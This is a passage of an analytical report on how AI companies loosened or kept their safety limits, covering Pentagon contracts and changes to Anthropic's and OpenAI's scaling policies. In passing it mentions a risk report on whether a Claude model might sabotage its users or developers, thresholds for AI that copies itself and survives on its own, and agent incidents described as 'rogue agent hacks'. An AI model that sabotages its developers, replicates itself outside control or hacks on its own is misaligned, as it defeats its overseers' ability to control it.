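After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement on March 2, though they had not yet formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it. The new language rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The published additions don't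 change the clause on weapons.

The Intercept (2026) objected that neither side would release the contract itself. The news outlet later sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, in which a section called "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. That section might contain stronger protections than the published paragraph, or none.

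Another document in the release described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract. If they are right, OpenAI resisted a request to loosen its safeguards, and the public learned of the request only because a draft was released by mistake.

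### What Google, xAI and others accepted

Google's April 2026 deal allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. According to The Next Web, the deal says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is broader than OpenAI's clause in that it expressly includes target selection and doesn't depend on what Pentagon policy requires. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and someone has to decide what oversight and control are "appropriate".

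Google would probably not have the final say. An anonymous source said its Pentagon contract gives the company no veto, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

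Less is known about the other companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Elon Musk's xAI had already given the Pentagon broad access for classified work. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among eight companies with agreements for "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but OpenAI's and Google's wording differs, so the terms may not be the same for every company.

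| Company | Allowed use | Known wording on autonomous weapons | Known means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | Own filters, cloud-only access, termination |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | Reportedly no veto |
| SpaceX (xAI) | "Lawful operational use" | None published | None published |
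| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | None published | None published |

The documents Biddle obtained on Google and xAI have no oversight section like OpenAI's. But The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified work, and those may include one.

In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. In at least this case, the company was stricter than its later contract required.

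### Bans on military use

Three large AI companies had rules against military work and gave up at least part of them within about 13 months.

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" use and no weapons development | No developing or using weapons; other military work possible | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cyber defense |
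| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | The same ban, with an exception for US defense agencies and contractors | US security and American leadership in open models |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned uses; a promise of human oversight and respect for international law | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |

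Biddle recalls that Google's old pledge covered weapons and any other technology meant mainly to injure people or help others do so. The companies' old rules were closer to absolute bans than Anthropic's "not yet" limit, because they set no condition for the technology to meet. None of the companies claimed that its models had become reliable enough for war. All three changes loosened the rules, because they allowed more uses without new evidence of safety.

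The companies loosened their limits in different ways. OpenAI narrowed its ban on military use but kept the part about weapons. Meta made an exception without changing Llama's usage policy, so anyone who read only the policy would have thought that nothing had changed. Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue.

Some of the companies' stated reasons are reasonable. A blanket ban on military use rules out software few people would object to, such as a program that protects a hospital on an army base from hackers. That justifies a narrower ban like OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop a pledge that was already about weapons and surveillance. Google's argument about competition could justify almost any change, since there will always be a competitor.

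### Anthropic's safety policy since 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better comparison with the directive, because its requirements depend on what the technology can do. It covers catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and is separate from the usage policy behind the dispute with the Pentagon. The weapons limit allows a weapon to be used once it is good enough, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

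The first version, from September 2023, grouped these safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Its central promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers each version since then.

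| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.0 | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard leaves out all sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more general promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | Looser |
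| 3.0 | Regular public risk reports and safety goals | Tighter |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all with regular clearance | Looser |

Some of the looser rules came from experience. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic also admitted in the same update that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. A longer interval may produce better tests, but it also made a deadline Anthropic had missed easier to meet, and an outsider can't easily tell which mattered more.

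Version 2.0 also downgraded a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own. Reaching it would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but would lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, didn't need ASL-3 protection. An overly strict threshold is the best kind of reason to loosen a limit, but Anthropic made that judgment itself.

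### Safeguards that switched on

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include stronger security for the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, so it acted as a precaution. The limit worked as intended, even though it burdened the company. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections.

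Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in version 2.2. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model. Anthropic may be right, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

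Anthropic has kept smaller promises too. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It had promised to do this for its most capable models, although it had decided that this model didn't cross the threshold that required such an analysis. In October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

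### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The policy doesn't mention the Pentagon. Its stated reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the most careless companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

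Anthropic now has to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is significantly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs. With three companies at the frontier, a single careless rival would release Anthropic from the second commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else did it first.

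Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals took its customers. But the argument has no bearing on whether Anthropic's own models are safe. The company concedes that the situation it worries about "has not yet arisen". It loosened the limit because of a prediction about its competitors, without showing that any safety condition had been met.

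The limit was also about to become more demanding. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. By November 10 it had determined that it had met the current version of that threshold, which it had narrowed in July to apply only if AI progress as a whole was speeding up. It based this determination on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that model probably hasn't met the threshold. Both can be true, since the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

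Under the current policy, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, close logging of the company's own AI development, and risk reports with outside review, but it doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic has since paused some work anyway. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also paused some training for several weeks after two safety incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

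Anthropic has recently been more cautious than some people expected it to be when it gave up its promise to pause. But its chief executive calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The old promise was valuable because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a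 high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before using this clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These restrictions are useful, and the public acknowledgment would make any use of the clause visible, but OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met. Although adding the clause didn't itself weaken any safeguard, it created an exception that the company could use later, much like the directive's waiver.

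In July 2025, OpenAI also activated safeguards under this framework for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, it acted as a precaution, treating the model as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

### How much can a few cases show?

The three military bans are on this list because they were loosened, so counting these changes doesn't show that company limits usually loosen. A ban that a company kept for five years makes no headlines, so it is unlikely to appear in a list like this one.

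Three companies would be too few to prove much even if they had been chosen at random. If each had only a 37 percent chance of loosening its ban, all three would still do so about 1 time in 20. The cases also aren't independent, because the companies faced the same competitors, government and fear of China.

The record of Anthropic's policy is more complete, because the company logs every version. But it covers only one company, and Anthropic's openness makes it look worse than a competitor that publishes no changes, or no policy. Counting how many changes loosened or tightened the policy also wouldn't help much, because ending the promise to pause matters far more than changing who receives an unredacted report.

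The cases show that companies can loosen their limits without evidence that the technology has become safer. They also show that companies sometimes enforce their limits even when doing so is inconvenient, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Finding out which is more common would require listing every limit the leading companies had published by a certain date, such as January 1, 2024, and checking what happened to each. Even that study would miss the limits in unpublished contracts, where the Pentagon has the most influence.
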